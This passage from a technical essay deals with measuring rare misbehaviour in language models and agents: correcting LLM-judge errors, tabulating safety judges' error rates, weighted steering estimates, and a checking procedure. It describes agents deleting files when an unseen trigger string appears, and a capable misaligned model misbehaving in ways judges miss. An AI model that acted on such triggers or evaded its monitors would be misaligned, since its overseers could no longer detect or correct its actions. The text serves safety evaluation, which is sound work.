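Pinterest applies the correction once $f$ reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. By that rule, someone checking a limit of 1 in 100,000 could ignore false positives only if $f$ were below about 1 in a million. Confirming that would take about 3 million responses that people had labeled harmless, none of which the judge had flagged.

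The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of $r$ and $f$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate them from responses labeled by both people and the judge, and notes that evaluations typically report a point estimate with no confidence interval. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) shows that using too few labels can produce impossible rates. For one movie catalog, the estimate of $f$ came from three labeled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

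Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build this uncertainty into a test of whether a failure rate is below a permitted limit $\alpha$. They first convert $\alpha$ into the rate at which the judge would flag responses from a model exactly at the limit:

$$\alpha' = f + (r - f)\,\alpha.$$

The model passes if the measured rate is below $\alpha'$ by a margin that allows for sampling error and for uncertainty about $r$ and $f$. The paper's example uses a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels.

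The method becomes impractical when the permitted rate is 1 in 100,000. If $r$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 1 in 10,000, $\alpha'$ is 10.9 in 100,000. The judge would flag 10 in 100,000 responses from a perfectly safe model, so the test has to detect a difference of 0.9 in 100,000. By Feng and colleagues' formula, people would have to label about 3.3 million harmless responses to give a perfectly safe model an even chance of passing, even with unlimited judge labels. A direct test without a judge would take less work, because people would have to read only 300,000 responses.

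The better remedy is to have people review only the responses the judge flags. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a direct test of 300,000 responses produces about 30 false alarms, which one person can review in an afternoon. If reviewers reject every flagged response, the test has found no hits. Misbehavior the judge misses is a smaller problem, because it raises the upper bound only from $3/n$ to $3/(rn)$, where $r$ is the fraction of misbehavior the judge catches. If the judge catches 90%, the test needs about 333,000 samples instead of 300,000 to reach the same bound.

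### Measured judge errors

Published error rates for safety judges are far above 1 in 10,000. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tests four openly available judges on 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses. *SARSteer* (2025) compares a judge with human labels on 500 responses from models that accept audio, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) does so on 270 text responses.

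| Judge | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (Eiras and colleagues) | 12% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Eiras and colleagues) | 12% | 4% |
| HarmBench (Eiras and colleagues) | 22% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma (Eiras and colleagues) | 10% | 50% |
| Judge in *SARSteer* | 14% | 2% |
| Judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 13% | about 13% |

The last row differs from the paper's figures of 3.7% and 9.6%, which appear to be shares of all 270 responses. Dividing instead by the numbers of harmless and harmful responses, calculated from the paper's other figures, gives about 13% for each.

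Judges also disagree with one another and with human labels. Larsen's two judges gave the same label 89.1% of the time. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of 132 clear-cut responses, and Llama Guard did so on 102, though the sample deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges disagreed.

These error rates come from sets with many difficult cases, and direct tests would be hopeless if the same rates applied to everything a model writes. Plain refusals are much easier to judge. In Angell and colleagues' repeated-sampling experiment, Olmo-3-7B gave about 2.6 million responses to requests for which the judge never flagged a response. Selecting these requests excludes any that produced false positives, so the result overstates the judge's accuracy, but it suggests that false positives on routine refusals can be extremely rare.

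Searching for rare harmful responses also selects for harmless ones that the judge flags by mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 responses that the StrongREJECT judge had scored above 0.5, most of them produced by attacks on four models. By the paper's counts, people rated 5,205 of them (78%) harmless. (The paper prints the percentages the other way around, but it also reports fewer responses at each higher level of harm, which fits the counts.) One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge thousands of chances to flag something harmless. Angell and colleagues used the same judge with a cut-off of 0.75 and no attacks, so their share of false alarms could be much lower. Still, a single flagged response in 10,000 for a request is weak evidence of harm until someone has read it.

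### Judging steered and heated text

Weighted samples estimate the rate at which the judge would flag the target's own responses, including the judge's false alarms on them. The judge's errors on text that only the proposal would produce, such as incoherent text from a steered model, have little effect on the estimate because such text usually has a tiny weight.

The judge's dangerous mistakes are those on ordinary responses. A steered model that complies 12% of the time refuses the other 88%, and those refusals have weights of around 1 if steering changed little else. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 1,000 samples, the estimate rises by about 1 in 1,000. Dividing by 20 gives 5 in 100,000, which looks like proof of a breach of the permitted rate. A judge with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly flag at least one refusal in about 8% of tests.

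Reviewers can solve this problem too by reading the flagged responses. If they remove every false alarm, the weighted sum of the remaining responses is on average no higher than the true rate, so one twentieth of that sum is again a valid lower bound. With a 12% hit rate, they would have about 120 responses to read.

Misses are harder to find, and a judge that performs well on normal text may miss more when the style changes. Eiras and colleagues had a model rewrite their test responses as stories while keeping the content. People's labels didn't change, but the HarmBench judge's miss rate rose from 12% to 36% and ShieldGemma's from 50% to 70%. *SARSteer* includes steered outputs in its check, but the steering was toward safety and the paper gives one combined result for steered and unsteered text.

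Dobi and colleagues measure the judge's errors on a random part of the same weighted sample that produces the estimate. A language-model evaluator could likewise have people label some of the steered responses, including unflagged ones, and apply the usual weights to those labels. This measures the judge's errors on the responses that matter for the estimate, which a convenient set of ordinary responses may not include.

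Curve fitting has no weights to reduce the effect of the judge's false alarms on high-temperature nonsense. These false alarms count fully toward the measured rate and change the slope of the fitted line, so the evaluator has to check the judge separately at every temperature.

### Reasoning models and agents

Because of limited compute, Angell and colleagues tested only single responses from models that don't reason first, so their formula for reasoning models is untested. For conversations, they propose simulating the user. If $x_t$ is the model's response at turn $t$ and $H_t$ is everything before it, the weight is

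$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_t \mid H_t)}{Q(x_t \mid H_t)}.$$

The simulated user's messages add no factor to the weight, because the same simulator writes them whether or not the model is steered. The same reasoning should apply to a tool whose output depends only on what has happened so far, though the paper doesn't discuss tools. But the spread of the weights would grow with every steered turn. A mean squared weight of 1.5 per turn reaches about 3,300 after 20 turns, so an evaluator would probably have to limit steering to one or two turns.

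The result estimates the misbehavior rate with simulated users and tools. Reweighting the samples does not correct for a poor simulation, such as the one behind OpenAI's "calculator hacking" forecast.

For agents, the limit also needs to specify whether it applies to each model call or each task. An agent that calls the model 100 times per task, with a risk of 1 in 100,000 per call, fails about one task in 1,000. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 per task, a direct test needs 300,000 tasks. At an hour each, that is 34 years of total running time, spread over many machines.

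One advantage of agents is that software can verify some kinds of misbehavior. A log shows whether an agent deleted a file, so that part of the rate doesn't depend on a language-model judge. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the boundaries of an assignment, treats mechanically verified violations as a lower bound, then adds violations that a judge finds among the remaining runs. Because the judge flags too many runs, *ScopeBench* also reports a corrected rate, but only to show how sensitive the result is to judge error.

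### A cue that the test never includes

Suppose no test prompt contains the odd string that makes the coding agent in the earlier example delete files. The test results could then be accurate for the prompts used but irrelevant to the danger. If the string appears in one real request in 10,000, the true rate is ten times the limit. A direct test on 300,000 requests drawn from real traffic would almost certainly include the string, but a test of the same size on prompts written by the evaluator might not.

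Steering might make the agent delete files without this cue. The weighted estimate would correctly stay close to zero, because the unsteered agent doesn't delete files on those prompts. Some hits with negligible weights are still worth reading, since they may reveal something the model can do under conditions the test lacks.

No published test of these methods seems to have included such a cue. The nearest evidence is Angell and colleagues' finding that harmless-looking changes in wording can change the estimated rate by orders of magnitude. They also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could misbehave in ways the judge doesn't notice. People who read only flagged responses would miss this misbehavior too.

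### A checking procedure

An evaluator can find many of these errors before relying on an estimate. The first step is to write down the limit, the prompts, the judge's instructions, the number of samples and the rule for passing, because choosing among results afterward invalidates the bounds.

1. Test the method on behaviors common enough to count directly. For a behavior with a rate of 1 in 1,000, 100,000 direct samples give about 100 hits and a 10% error, and the weighted estimate should agree. This can expose coding mistakes, wrong token probabilities and poor proposals. The test behavior should resemble the rare one, because steering's success in PosteriorBench depended more on the behavior than on its rate. Xun and colleagues' published responses also let an evaluator test new code against known rates as low as 1 in 100,000.

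2. Compare two different proposals, such as a steered model and a model with an unusual system prompt. Both should give the same rate on average. If they disagree by more than their noise, the higher estimate deserves more attention, because missed routes make estimates too low. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both may have missed the same route. The evaluator can also combine proposals. Xun and colleagues found that mixing up to 16 system prompts covered more of the target's hits than the best single prompt did, with little further gain from adding more.

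3. Inspect the hits with the largest weights. A single dominant hit may be a lucky draw or a judge's mistake, and reading it takes a minute. Pinterest does something similar when a measured rate jumps. It runs the judge again on the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts before accepting the change as real.

4. Repeat the estimate at several settings. Changing the steering strength, or the point at which the target takes over, should not change a weighted estimate on average. If the estimate keeps rising as the steering gets weaker, the stronger versions are probably missing something that the target does. For a fitted curve, the equivalent check is to refit it without the most extreme setting.

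5. Reserve part of the budget for direct samples at the deployed settings. They limit how common a missed route can be, without any assumption about the proposal. With 100,000 responses to spend, an evaluator might steer 10,000 and draw 90,000 directly. If the direct samples contain no hits, the rate is probably below 3.3 in 100,000. That doesn't meet the limit, but it rules out a missed route with a rate of 1 in 10,000, like the one in the earlier example.
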